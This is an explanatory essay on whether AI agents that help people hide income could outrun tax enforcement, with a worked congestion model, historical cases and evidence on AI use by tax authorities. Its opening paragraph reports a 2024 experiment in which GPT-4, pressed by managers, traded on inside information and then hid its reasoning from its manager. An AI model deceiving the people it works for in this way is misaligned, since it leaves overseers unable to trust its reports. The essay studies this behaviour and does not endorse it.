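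*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* describes an older experiment, from 2024, that involved a financial rule and no violence. Researchers had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm whose managers were pressing for better results. It traded on inside information and then hid its reasons from its manager. Explicit prohibitions made the deception rarer but didn't end it. GPT-4 is several generations out of date, but insider trading resembles tax evasion in that the people it harms seldom know they have been harmed.

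### What developers tell their models to do

An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published instructions for model behaviour, had a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the rule as saying that the assistant must not produce illegal content or directly take illegal actions. An agent that files the illustrator's false return would break this rule, at least if we judge it as we would a human preparer. The rule less clearly covers an agent that only explains which payments the authority can't see.

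One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to prevent models from "causing serious harm to users or others", but six hundred dollars of unpaid tax does not seriously harm anyone. Another goal was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. That harm depends on the number of false returns, since one would hardly affect the company but a million would prompt a government to act against it.

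Whether harm justifies a refusal therefore still depends on whether we count the harm from one tax return or from all such returns. Honesty may be a better reason to refuse, because a return that leaves out known income is false however little harm it does.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it said, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On that view, a model should not refuse to help the illustrator based on its own estimate of what ten million such returns would do to the budget. OpenAI could still make that estimate itself and write a rule about tax, which the model would follow like any other.

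Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In January 2026 it released a new constitution for its Claude models, which *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with hard constraints against such things as helping with biological weapons. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the constitution, treat the rule of law as one of many considerations Claude should weigh.

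The January text does deal with scale, by having Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the answer that would be the best policy for all of them. It also warns that copies of a model make the same choices, so their mistakes add up. This is close to the argument for refusing the illustrator, but the exercise is mainly for deciding how to treat a question that most people ask innocently and a few ask to hurt someone. Nearly everyone who sends the illustrator's message wants the same modest thing, and there is no dangerous minority to look for, so Claude would have to add up the losses as well as imagine the senders. Nobody has published a test of whether it does.

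## When does evasion outrun enforcement?

If AI agents help more people evade tax, then by premise 4, tax authorities' enforcement capacity will not grow to match. An authority with the staff to examine 50,000 returns a year will examine 50,000 whether there are 60,000 evaders or 600,000, so each new evader makes evasion slightly safer for the others. This effect is called enforcement congestion.

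Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, used a classroom to explain how evasion can outrun enforcement in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). A teacher can give one unruly pupil her full attention. If eight misbehave at once, she can't do that for each of them, and they learn that they can get away with almost anything. The same teacher and pupils can therefore end up with either a quiet class or a wild one.

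Kleiman also gave a numerical example. Two people, Al and Bob, must each spend $10 to obey a rule. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authority can punish only one person, so each is better off doing whatever the other does. If Al alone breaks the rule, he pays $15 instead of $10. If both break it, each has a one in two chance of being punished and pays $7.50 on average, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying.

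Real taxpayers seldom know the odds so precisely. In the model in *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah 1990), people guess their risk of punishment mainly from their own experience and that of acquaintances. The published version (Sah 1991) uses these guesses to study how crime changes over time and why it may be more common in one group than in another that faces similar conditions. Bassetto and Phelan (2008) proved in *Tax Riots* that a tax system with random audits that looks ideal in theory can also produce a bad outcome, in which households hide income because they expect others to hide theirs.

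### A million filers and 50,000 examinations

A simple model with invented numbers shows when congestion becomes dangerous. A million people could each evade $1,000 of tax. The authority can examine 50,000 people a year and examines only evaders. An evader it catches pays the $1,000 plus a $1,000 penalty. The cost of evading differs from person to person, spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

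If a share *e* of the million evade, each evader's chance of an examination is 0.05/*e* (or certainty, if fewer than 50,000 evade). The average gain from evading, before its cost, is

$1,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.05/*e*) = $1,000 × (1 − 0.1/*e*)

People evade when the average gain from evading is larger than their own cost of doing it. With 100,000 evaders, each has a one in two chance of being examined and the average gain is zero, so nobody has a reason to evade.

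Suppose that 200,000 people evade one year, each with a 25 per cent chance of an examination and an average gain of $500. If the maximum cost of evading is $3,000, only a sixth of people can evade for less than $500, so the number of evaders falls to 167,000 the next year. Those who still evade face a 30 per cent chance of an examination, which cuts the average gain to $400 and the number of evaders to 133,000. Two years later nobody evades. The same thing happens from any starting point, so zero evasion is the only stable outcome.

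Now suppose that AI agents cut the maximum cost to $1,000. Half of all people then have a cost below $500, so 200,000 evaders become 500,000. Their chance of an examination is only 10 per cent and their average gain is $800, which brings in 800,000 the year after. The number settles where the share who evade equals the share who find it worthwhile:

*e* = 1 − 0.1/*e*, or *e*² − *e* + 0.1 = 0

The equation has two solutions, about 0.11 and 0.89. Evasion that starts below 11 per cent dies out, but above that it climbs to 89 per cent and stays there, and about $837 million of the $1 billion owed goes unpaid.

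| Maximum cost of evading | Tipping point | Where evasion then settles | Examinations needed to rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | None | No evasion | About 42,000 |
| $2,000 | 14% | 36% | 62,500 |
| $1,000 | 11% | 89% | 125,000 |
| $500 | 11% | 100% | 250,000 |

Cheap evasion does not cause a collapse by itself in this model. When almost nobody evades, almost nobody starts, however cheap it is, because a lone evader is certain to be caught. Even when evasion costs nothing, the tipping point is 10 per cent of filers, because evading loses money on average as long as the chance of an examination is above one half. Something else has to raise evasion past that point, such as a recession, an unpopular new tax, or a popular agent that begins to hide income for 150,000 of the million filers in a single season.

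The case for refusal therefore doesn't require every agent to refuse. The authority can cope with a few permissive ones as long as they and the existing evaders together stay below the tipping point.

Cheap evasion makes a collapse much harder to reverse. When evasion costs at most $1,000, the authority needs more than 125,000 examinations a year, two and a half times its original 50,000, to bring evasion down from 89 per cent. Once evasion falls below 11 per cent, 50,000 are enough. Kleiman likewise concluded that a temporary increase in enforcement against crime can have a lasting effect, and that an authority with more capacity may end up punishing fewer people because its threats are believable.

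The model assumes that the authority can tell who is evading, which favours the authority. If the authority instead picked 50,000 of the million filers at random, everyone would face a 5 per cent chance of being picked, no matter how many others evaded. This would remove the congestion and the tipping point, but also the safe outcome. The average gain from evading would always be $900, so each cut in the cost of evading would lead directly to more evasion. With a maximum cost of $3,000, 30 per cent of people would evade, rising to 90 per cent with a maximum of $1,000.

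Real authorities are somewhere in between. They catch nearly everyone who leaves out a wage, but their choice of which returns to check for payments like the illustrator's $2,400 is closer to random. Low evasion is therefore least stable for income like hers, which is the most exposed to a gradual rise in evasion as agents get cheaper.

### Threatening people in order

In theory, an authority can relieve congestion without hiring anyone if it announces the order in which it will punish offenders. If Al is first on the list, he obeys. Bob then knows that he would be the only offender, so he obeys as well. The authority could extend the list to Charlie, Dan and everyone after them.

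People are less logical than this theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020), players decided whether to settle a tax debt. Auditing them in a known order produced more settlements than auditing them at random, but fewer than the theory predicted. Compliance under random audits did not systematically fall to the low level that the most pessimistic version of the theory predicted.

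The same three economists then tried the idea in Jesús María, a fairly prosperous district of Lima. The district could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month, but far more people were late with their property tax. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) randomly divided 13,432 late payers into two groups. The district followed its usual practice with one group, warning nearly everybody and later acting against some of them. In the other group, it gave a firm deadline to the 400 people at the top of a ranking and moved on to the next person each time somebody paid.

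Over five months the district collected 9.2 per cent more from the second group, or 7.5 per cent more after a correction for a few very large payments. It seized money 533 times in that group and 531 times in the other, so the gain came from the order of the threats. The district adopted a simplified version afterwards.

An authority that cannot hire more staff can therefore still get more from the staff it has. But Jesús María knew who owed what, whereas a tax authority does not know who has hidden cash sales. It could announce that it will examine cafés first and illustrators next, but this would work only if each café owner believed that an examiner would find the missing sales.

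### What happened after the poll tax

The best historical evidence on how evasion spreads comes from Britain. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax in England and Wales with the poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult. Many people thought it unfair, and campaigners urged them not to register or pay. Three years later a new government replaced the poll tax with the council tax, which was again based on the value of people's homes.

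Besley, Jensen and Persson, in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, followed 346 local councils from 1980 to 2009 and measured evasion as the share of local tax due that a council failed to collect. Evasion averaged just under 3 per cent before the poll tax and between 10 and 15 per cent during it. It was still 6.3 per cent in the first two years of the council tax, which had replaced the unpopular poll tax.

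The councils with the most poll-tax evasion had looked much like the others during the 1980s, but their evasion stayed higher for about ten years after 1993. Besley and colleagues estimate the total loss at between £3.94 billion and £5.46 billion in 2009 prices, with roughly half of it coming after the government abolished the poll tax.

Besley and colleagues think evasion lasted because people feel less ashamed to evade when they see many others doing it, and they regain their sense of shame slowly. Congestion does not seem to explain why it lasted. Councils in both groups issued about the same number of court summonses per reminder, and businesses in the high-evasion councils paid their own local taxes as reliably as businesses elsewhere.

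This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the argument about AI agents. It shows that a short shock can damage compliance for a decade, and that the damage can spread through people's sense of what is normal even when enforcement holds up. But evasion came back down even after reaching four or five times its old level.

Part of the reason is that the government removed the cause by abolishing the unpopular tax. A government could not take back an open-weight model that thousands of people had copied. If agents made evasion permanently easier, it would not fall all the way back to its old level. On the other hand, many people refused to pay the poll tax as a protest. Far fewer may cheat on a tax that most people accept, even if agents make cheating easier.

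### A flood of claims

A more recent American case involved paid helpers and little anger. In March 2020 Congress created the Employee Retention Credit, a subsidy for employers that kept staff on during the pandemic. It was eventually worth up to $26,000 per employee, and employers could claim it years later by amending old payroll tax returns. Promoters advertised it heavily, did the paperwork and took a share of the refund, so employers paid almost nothing up front to make a claim.

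By September 2023 the IRS had received about 3.6 million claims. It stopped processing new ones and raised its target time for processing older ones from 90 to 180 days. In June 2024 it said that it had reviewed more than a million claims, worth $86 billion. It found clear signs of error in 10 to 20 per cent of them and considered another 60 to 70 per cent unacceptably risky.

The promoters did roughly what a permissive AI agent would do. They made doubtful claims easier to file for a great many people at once, and the volume overwhelmed the staff who had to check them. Employers with valid claims had to wait too. In 2025 Congress barred payment of some late claims, even valid ones.

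Many of these employers had believed the promoters, so their claims were mistakes rather than evasion. The IRS could also protect itself easily by stopping payments. It can't do that with the illustrator, because officials can see a false refund claim before they pay it but never see the income she leaves out.

### Paying because other people pay

Laboratory experiments support the idea that people adjust their honesty to that of others. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 people how much of their money they would put into a common pool, given what the other three members of their group put in. Each player would have earned more by keeping everything. About half contributed more when the others did, a pattern economists call conditional cooperation. About 30 per cent contributed nothing, whatever the others did.

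When people play such games repeatedly, contributions usually shrink because the conditional cooperators cut back when others give little. If taxpayers did the same, each evader would make others less honest as well as lowering their risk of being caught. But taxpayers can't see their neighbours' returns, whereas the players could see what others gave. Minnesota's letters telling taxpayers that most people comply had little or no effect.

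Research on crime is mixed on whether lawbreaking spreads from person to person. *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996) estimates that people influence one another most in petty crimes such as theft, and hardly at all in murder and rape. Tax evasion resembles theft more than murder, which suggests that it could spread. But *Is Crime Contagious?* (2007) used an experiment that helped poor families move to different neighbourhoods, and found no evidence that living among more crime led people to commit more of it.

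An AI agent could reveal other people's evasion, which is seldom visible now. It might tell the illustrator, for example, that most of its users in her position leave such payments out. Even an offer to omit the income that mentioned no one else might make the omission seem normal.

### Fewer auditors, steady compliance

The main evidence against a spiral is that US enforcement has weakened for years without one. According to GAO, the share of individual returns that the IRS audited fell from 0.9 per cent for tax year 2010 to 0.25 per cent for 2019, mostly because the agency had fewer staff. GAO's *IRS Audit Rates* records an earlier fall of about 70 per cent between 1996 and 2000. Yet the IRS put voluntary compliance at about 84 per cent for 2001 and at 85 per cent for 2014 to 2016.

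The 2022 figure, also 85 per cent, is weak evidence because it is largely an assumption. The earlier figures are better evidence because they rest on audits of those years. Audits had already fallen by 40 per cent between tax years 2010 and 2014, without a noticeable drop in compliance.

People may not have noticed the fall in the audit rate. Someone who knows a hundred taxpayers would hear of roughly one audit a year at a rate of 0.9 per cent, and one every four years at 0.25 per cent, which is too few to judge the rate reliably in either case. Fewer audits also matter little for wages and other income that third parties report. In the model of a million filers, a cut in examinations may have no effect while evasion is low. The US record shows that a country can lose many of its auditors without a collapse in compliance, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if evasion became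 easier at the same time.

The current IRS cuts are a harder test. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) cites figures from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, showing that examination and collection staff fell 36 per cent, from 27,217 in the autumn of 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. Across the whole IRS, TIGTA (2026) counted 31,273 departures in a year, about 30 per cent of the workforce, and some 2,000 new hires.

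The IRS started about 307,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, compared with 387,000 the year before. (TIGTA gives the fall as 30 per cent, but these counts imply about 21 per cent.) It processed almost 162.8 million individual returns (IRS, 2026), so it started roughly one audit for every 530 returns. Audits are much more common among very rich people. For tax year 2021, the IRS's *Compliance presence* gives an audit rate of 6.6 per cent for people who reported $10 million or more.

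The IRS division that audits small businesses and the self-employed started no new examinations from March 2025 until the end of September because it did not know what resources it would have, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). So people like the illustrator and the café owner, whose income is the easiest to hide, were the least likely to be audited. New audits of partnerships also fell, from 6,709 in fiscal year 2023 to 1,589 in 2025.

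In the model of a million filers, a 36 per cent cut would leave the authority with 32,000 examinations. That cut would create a second stable outcome even if evading became no cheaper. With a maximum cost of $3,000, evasion would settle at about 25 per cent once it passed 9 per cent. The United States may soon have fewer examiners and cheaper agents, both of which favour evasion.

Federal tax receipts have held up so far, reaching a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025. But receipts rise with wages and prices, and because audits can take years to finish, last year's revenue still reflects the work of staff who have since left. Audit revenue has already fallen from $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

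### What an audit is worth

An audit brings in more than the tax the auditor finds, because people who have been audited tend to report more afterwards. Boning, Hendren and colleagues measured this using IRS records in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. A dollar spent on audits at first raises $2.17 on average, and fuller reporting in later years brings in at least three times that amount. Counting both effects, a dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes returns more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

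If that ratio applied to the $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue, the Treasury would lose about another $10 billion over the following years. The full loss could be larger, because the estimate covers only the people the IRS audits and not those who comply more because a friend or competitor was audited. Boning and colleagues also found that the audits the IRS gave up between 2010 and 2014 would have brought in about as much as the average audit and cost less.

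Forecasts of the total loss depend heavily on how taxpayers react. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, estimated that laying off about 18,000 IRS employees would cost a net $159 billion over ten years, according to Accounting Today's *IRS lost 31% of auditors in DOGE downsizing*. If many people responded by complying less, the loss could reach $1.6 trillion, or $160 billion a year, which is about 3 per cent of current federal receipts. That is a large loss, but the government would still be able to tax.

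Others expect worse. Slow Boring's *Trump is crippling the tax police* describes a spiral in which more cheating lowers the odds of detection, which leads to more cheating, until anyone with complicated taxes feels foolish for being honest. This fairly summarizes the combined effect of congestion and conditional cooperation. The American figures don't yet show such a spiral, but they would be slow to reflect one.

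Premise 4 is therefore true of the United States at the moment, though not because of AI. Enforcement capacity is shrinking because the government chose to shrink it. Authorities may be able to replace examiners with software. However, *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a theoretical study, finds that better monitoring changes how firms behave only above a certain level of investment, and that below that level it may just create more work.

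### Who pays when others stop

The factual part of premise 5 concerns what a state loses when evasion spreads, which is more than revenue. When revenue is lost, somebody has to make it up or go without what it paid for. Americans still pay roughly $146 billion a year in tax on kinds of income that others barely report. If all of that were lost, replacing it would take about $970 a year from each of 150 million taxpayers, and most of the extra would come from employees, who can't hide their wages.

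Britain did something similar in 1991, when the government raised VAT from 15 to 17.5 per cent to cut poll-tax bills. Shoppers who had paid their poll tax in full also paid the higher VAT.

Evasion also hurts honest competitors. At a combined tax rate of 25 per cent, a decorator who declares a $100 job keeps $75. One who hides the income can charge $75 for the same job and keep as much. If enough decorators do this, an honest one has to cheat, accept less or find other work. Evasion can spread this way even if people feel as ashamed of it as before and have no idea how likely an audit is.

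Worse public services could have the same effect. Lazebnik and Shami (2025), in *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence Using Dual Large Language Model and Deep Reinforcement*, built a simulated economy whose citizens were run partly by language models. Neither strong enforcement nor efficient public services did much to keep evasion down without the other. The simulated citizens may only reproduce descriptions of taxpayers in the models' training data, but the result is plausible. A government that loses revenue may have to cut enforcement and services at the same time.

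### Bad records, blunt taxes and closer watching

Governments use tax returns for much more than collecting tax. During the pandemic, Britain based its grants to self-employed people on the profits they had declared in earlier years. Traders who had hidden income got less help, and officials had no good way to know how many people were in need. Evasion also distorts economic statistics, because a country whose small businesses hide half their profits looks poorer than it is.

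Poor records also make enforcement harder. An examiner who sees that one café reports much less profit than similar cafés has a reason to look more closely. If most cafés hide a third of their sales, none of them stands out, and an honest café may look odd. The authority in the model could aim all its examinations at evaders. A real authority would get worse at identifying evaders as evasion spread, so it would be more likely to lose control than the model suggests.

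A government that can't trust what people report can tax things they can't hide. England taxed windows from 1696 to 1851 because an inspector could count them from the street, and some owners bricked up windows to reduce their tax. Rulers in early modern Europe had few other options. *The political costs of taxation* describes how their weak administrations limited the taxes they could use, and how their attempts to raise more revenue often fell hardest on the poor and provoked resistance.

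Poorer countries still make this trade. Many tax some firms on their sales instead of their profits, because firms can invent costs more easily than they can hide sales. Michael Best and colleagues estimated in 2015 that this greatly reduced evasion in Pakistan. But a tax on sales ignores differences in profit. Suppose a grocer and a consultant each have sales of $500,000, on which the grocer makes a profit of $10,000 and the consultant $400,000. A 1 per cent tax on sales takes $5,000 from each, half of the grocer's profit and little more than 1 per cent of the consultant's.

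The other option is to watch people more closely. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks tell the IRS each year how much money had flowed into and out of most customers' accounts. Congress dropped the plan after protests about privacy. If cheap agents led many more people to hide income, the case for such a law would become stronger, but it would also burden people who declare all their income, because banks would report on their accounts too.

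## Can tax authorities and regulators keep up by using AI themselves?

Tax authorities can buy the same technology as evaders. If AI raised enforcement capacity as fast as it lowers the cost of evading, premise 4 would be false and the case for agents that refuse would be much weaker. So far AI has made authorities better at spotting suspicious returns, but it has done less to help them collect more money.

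### From a suspicious return to a payment

Suppose the café owner hides enough cash sales to save $600 in tax. The authority has to complete six steps to get that money.

The tax authority starts by matching her return with what card companies and banks have reported, but finds nothing because nobody reported the cash. It then gives the return a risk score, an estimate based on past audits of how much tax is likely to be missing from a return like hers. Her score is high because she claims a lot of spending on coffee and milk for so few sales. An official decides which of the high-scoring returns to examine. An examiner asks for her till records and bank statements and works out what she really sold. She can dispute the result, first with the authority and then in court. If she loses and still doesn't pay, the authority has to collect the debt by sending reminders, agreeing to a payment plan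 or seizing her money.

AI helps tax authorities most with scoring cases for audit. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an IRS model usually produces a score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit. AI can also shorten the examination. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) describes how IRS agents use it to draft document requests. An OECD official said in June 2026 that some authorities had cut the time spent tracking unpaid VAT from nine months to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026).

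If every examination took a third of the staff time, an authority that now examines 50,000 returns a year could examine 150,000, more than the 125,000 needed in the model of a million filers when evading costs at most $1,000. But nine months is calendar time, much of which a case may spend in a queue. The later steps are also harder to shorten. Suppose a case takes 100 hours of work: 10 to select it, 40 to examine it and 50 for the dispute and collection. If AI eliminates the first 10 hours and halves the next 40, the case takes 70 hours and the authority can handle 43 per cent more cases. That would be a large gain, but much smaller than the change in the café owner's cost of evading, which an agent cut from $800 to $5 in the earlier example.

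### What better targeting has achieved

The most careful measurement comes from Italy, where Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, studied the tax returns of 4.7 million sole traders, of which the tax authority audits only about 2 per cent. They trained an algorithm on the results of some 160,000 audits to predict how much tax a trader was hiding in each return, using about 250 pieces of information such as turnover, costs and line of business.

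To test such an algorithm, researchers need to know what an audit would have found on a return that nobody audited. Battaglini and colleagues got round this by using the fact that Italy has five years to audit a return. They took the audits from the first three years, dropped the 10 per cent that the algorithm rated least promising, and replaced them with returns that the same local office had audited only in the fourth or fifth year. The swap raised detected evasion by 39 per cent, or €175 million a year. (The often-quoted figure of 38 per cent comes from the 2022 working paper.)

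This calculation used old audits, so nobody had a chance to adapt to the algorithm. Much of the gain also depends on choosing the best replacements. When Battaglini and colleagues replaced the worst audits with average ones, detected evasion rose by only 6.5 per cent.

Recovering the money was harder than finding it. When the algorithm ranked returns by how much the authority would recover, recoveries rose by 29 per cent, but that was only €28 million a year. About 7 per cent of audited taxpayers appealed, and another 37 per cent neither appealed nor paid on time. Battaglini and colleagues assumed that the authority recovered nothing in these cases, so the true gain is probably larger, but staff would have to pursue each debt to collect the extra money.

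The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* summarises several trials elsewhere that ran into the same problem. In Senegal, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit when an algorithm rather than an inspector had chosen it. The audits chosen by inspectors also uncovered more evasion, perhaps because inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the data. In India, a model accurately identified "ghost firms", which exist to sell false invoices, but the authority did not collect significantly more tax. Its auditors lacked the time to follow up, and the signs the model detected were not always violations they could act on.

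AI seems to do better where officials can quickly check whether fraud occurred. A customs officer can open a crate and compare its contents with the declaration, but no one can inspect last year's cash sales in the same way. In Paraguay, results suggest that an algorithm could raise the share of inspected shipments containing fraud from 18 to 73 per cent while cutting full inspections by about 70 per cent. At those rates, customs officers who used to find 180 frauds in 1,000 inspections would find about 219 in 300.

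### More software, fewer examiners

Most tax authorities now use some AI. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that the share using it across 58 countries and territories rose from 9 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2023, and that another 24 per cent were introducing it. The lower figure cited earlier, 48.5 per cent, comes from a broader OECD inventory, which covers 108 administrations according to Stenbøg's *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (2026). Tax authorities most often use AI to catch fraud and evasion. Greece, for example, searches satellite images for unreported buildings and swimming pools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) describes.

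These figures count any authority that uses AI, so they don't show how much AI adds. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) credits AI and advanced analytics with helping to protect or recover £10 billion. All of HMRC's compliance work brought in £50.2 billion. The £10 billion is what HMRC gained in cases where it used these tools, and older methods would have caught some of it. HMRC also made 306,000 compliance checks, 10,000 fewer than the year before, although it had taken on more than 1,600 extra compliance officers. It still plans to recruit 5,500 compliance officers by 2030, so it evidently doesn't expect software to replace them.

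The chief executive of the IRS wants an "AI-first IRS". Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount has hardly changed since the previous year's cuts. In June 2025 it had 43 AI projects for catching non-compliance and fraud, and the Government Accountability Office found that 18 of them were in operation. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the agency was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

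The staff cuts have also weakened the IRS's AI work. One IRS research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI. An official there told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model trained to choose returns for audit, because it might have nobody left to do the audits (FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*).

Simple automation has worked better for the IRS in collecting debts. Collection revenue rose by 17 per cent between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, largely because the agency restarted automated notices it had paused during the pandemic, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Treasury officials have since claimed a 12 per cent rise in enforcement revenue for the first five months of fiscal year 2026. But most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances, as Reuters' *Tax enforcement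 weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* notes, so the rise doesn't show that the IRS is finding more hidden income. Automated notices can't collect the illustrator's $600 if the IRS doesn't know she owes it.

### Removing the chance to evade

A tax authority has less need to catch evaders if someone other than the taxpayer reports the income. Several new rules extend this reporting to transactions that used to be private.

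Under mandatory e-invoicing, a business sends its invoices through an official system or reports them to the tax authority at about the time of the sale. The authority can then compare the VAT that a seller declares with the VAT that its customers reclaim. Italy has required e-invoicing for most sales between businesses since 2019. The European Union will require it for cross-border sales between businesses from July 2030, and Britain plans to introduce it in 2029. *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (2022), by Matthieu Bellon and colleagues, found that firms in Peru reported over 5 per cent more sales, purchases and value added in their first year of e-invoicing. Most of the increase came from small firms and from sectors where evasion had been common.

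E-invoicing doesn't reveal sales made without an invoice. Business customers want invoices to reclaim VAT, but consumers have no such reason to ask for one. The Brazilian state of São Paulo offered shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets for requesting receipts. Joana Naritomi estimated in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019) that the scheme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21 per cent over four years. The state paid for the rewards with part of the extra tax.

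Digital record-keeping mainly guards against mistakes, because software cannot flag a cash job that a trader never records. Since April 2026, British sole traders and landlords with income above £50,000 have had to keep digital records and send HMRC a summary every quarter. HMRC also arranged for prompts about business expenses to appear in the software that 3.2 million small businesses use. Together with messages to 1.2 million taxpayers, the prompts brought in £36.4 million in their first year.

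Since 2023, online platforms in the European Union have had to report what their sellers earn, and British platforms have had to do so since 2024. If the illustrator sold her drawings as commissions through such a platform, the tax authority would learn of even a small sum. In the United States, Congress had voted to make payment platforms report anyone who received more than $600 a year, but in 2025 it restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions. Her $2,400 would fall far below that, and none of these rules covers a private client who pays her directly.

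Governments have made the most progress on offshore accounts. For 2024, HMRC received details of over 11 million accounts from 104 countries and territories. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that sharing account information in this way helped to cut offshore evasion by about two-thirds in less than ten years. The Cryptoasset Reporting Framework extends this sharing to digital assets. Since January 2026, British crypto exchanges have had to collect information on their customers' transactions for an annual report to HMRC, which will swap it with other countries. Because the framework relies on exchanges and similar firms to report, it covers people who hold coins in their own wallets only when they deal with such a firm.

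### Why evaders may stay ahead

Where no such report exists, the authority depends on its risk scores, and evaders can learn to beat them. The IRS keeps its selection criteria secret for this reason. A café owner who files one return a year learns almost nothing about the criteria, but a company whose agent files 100,000 returns could see which users received audit letters and adjust the next year's returns to look more ordinary.

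Having to look ordinary limits how much profit a business can hide. If cafés of a certain size usually declare a profit of $60,000, an owner who made $70,000 can hide $10,000 without standing out, but not $50,000. Tax authorities can use this limit. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) argue in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* that releasing some information about audits can raise compliance. If the authority promised not to audit cafés that declared at least $60,000, an owner who had planned to declare $40,000 might declare more to be safe. But the limit weakens as evasion spreads, because the profit that cafés usually declare falls.

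Models that score tax returns for risk also tend to miss the kinds of evasion that examiners missed in the audits used to train them. When the IRS allows for evasion that its examiners miss, its estimate of unreported individual tax rises from $145 billion to $278 billion (GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024)). A model trained on the examiners' findings learns to recognise the first $145 billion but may learn little about the rest. Fewer audits also leave the IRS with less data to train the next model.

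AI may also increase the wrong kind of audit. It could help the IRS send more letters about one or two items on a return, as Sahadi (2026) explains in *What are your chances of being audited*. The IRS can question an odd deduction by letter, but letters are a poor way to find unreported cash income, and visiting a business takes far more time and staff.

Criminal cases are even slower. More than 1,100 people were awaiting trial in HMRC cases in 2025-26. The courts convicted 260 defendants that year, 87 per cent of those tried. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the backlog. Better software could add to the backlog by finding more suspects.

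### The authority's advantages

The state can see everyone's records at once, which no evader can pay to do. The café owner's agent can make her own books consistent, but it can't change what her suppliers, landlord and bank have recorded. To file a false return that matches all their records, she would need their help or have to know exactly what they had reported.

The records agents leave could also help the authority choose whom to audit, because American law lets the IRS ask a court for records about a group of taxpayers it can't yet name. In 2017 a federal court ordered the crypto exchange Coinbase to hand over records on about 14,000 customers under this law. A similar order to an AI company that keeps its users' conversations could cover everyone who told its agent to leave out income, and the authority could use AI to search the records it received. Such an order would deter many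 people, including some with honest questions about tax. Careful evaders would switch to models on their own computers, so the order would mostly catch careless ones, though there are probably a great many of them.

### When the authority is wrong

An authority could keep up more easily if it let software decide cases without waiting for proof. But when evasion is uncommon, even an accurate risk score flags many innocent people. Suppose that 50,000 of a million taxpayers evade, and that a score flags 90 per cent of evaders and 5 per cent of honest taxpayers. It flags 45,000 evaders and 47,500 honest taxpayers. If the authority bills all of them, more than half the bills are wrong.

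The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how much harm a tax authority's use of AI can do. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the score, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, often had to repay the entire allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

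The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It had promised each victim at least €30,000, and compensation has cost billions of euros in total.

The model was only part of the cause. The authority had also pursued parents because of tips and suspicions about particular childcare agencies, and until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld its demands for full repayment. Human review and a right of appeal didn't protect these families, because the reviewer couldn't question the score and the court applied the same harsh rule.

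Britain had a milder case in 2025, when HMRC stopped Child Benefit for about 23,500 claimants after incomplete travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. HMRC has apologised and changed its checks. Mistakes like these also make people trust the authority less, and it depends on the goodwill of those who pay without being forced to.

### Which duties can the state defend alone?

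A state can probably protect taxes on wages, pensions, investment income and foreign bank accounts even if every AI agent is willing to help evaders, because third parties report the income and software can match their reports to tax returns. With e-invoicing it can protect most VAT on sales between businesses, though it will still need investigators for ghost firms. It can also hold back refunds until it has checked the claims, as the IRS did with the Employee Retention Credit.

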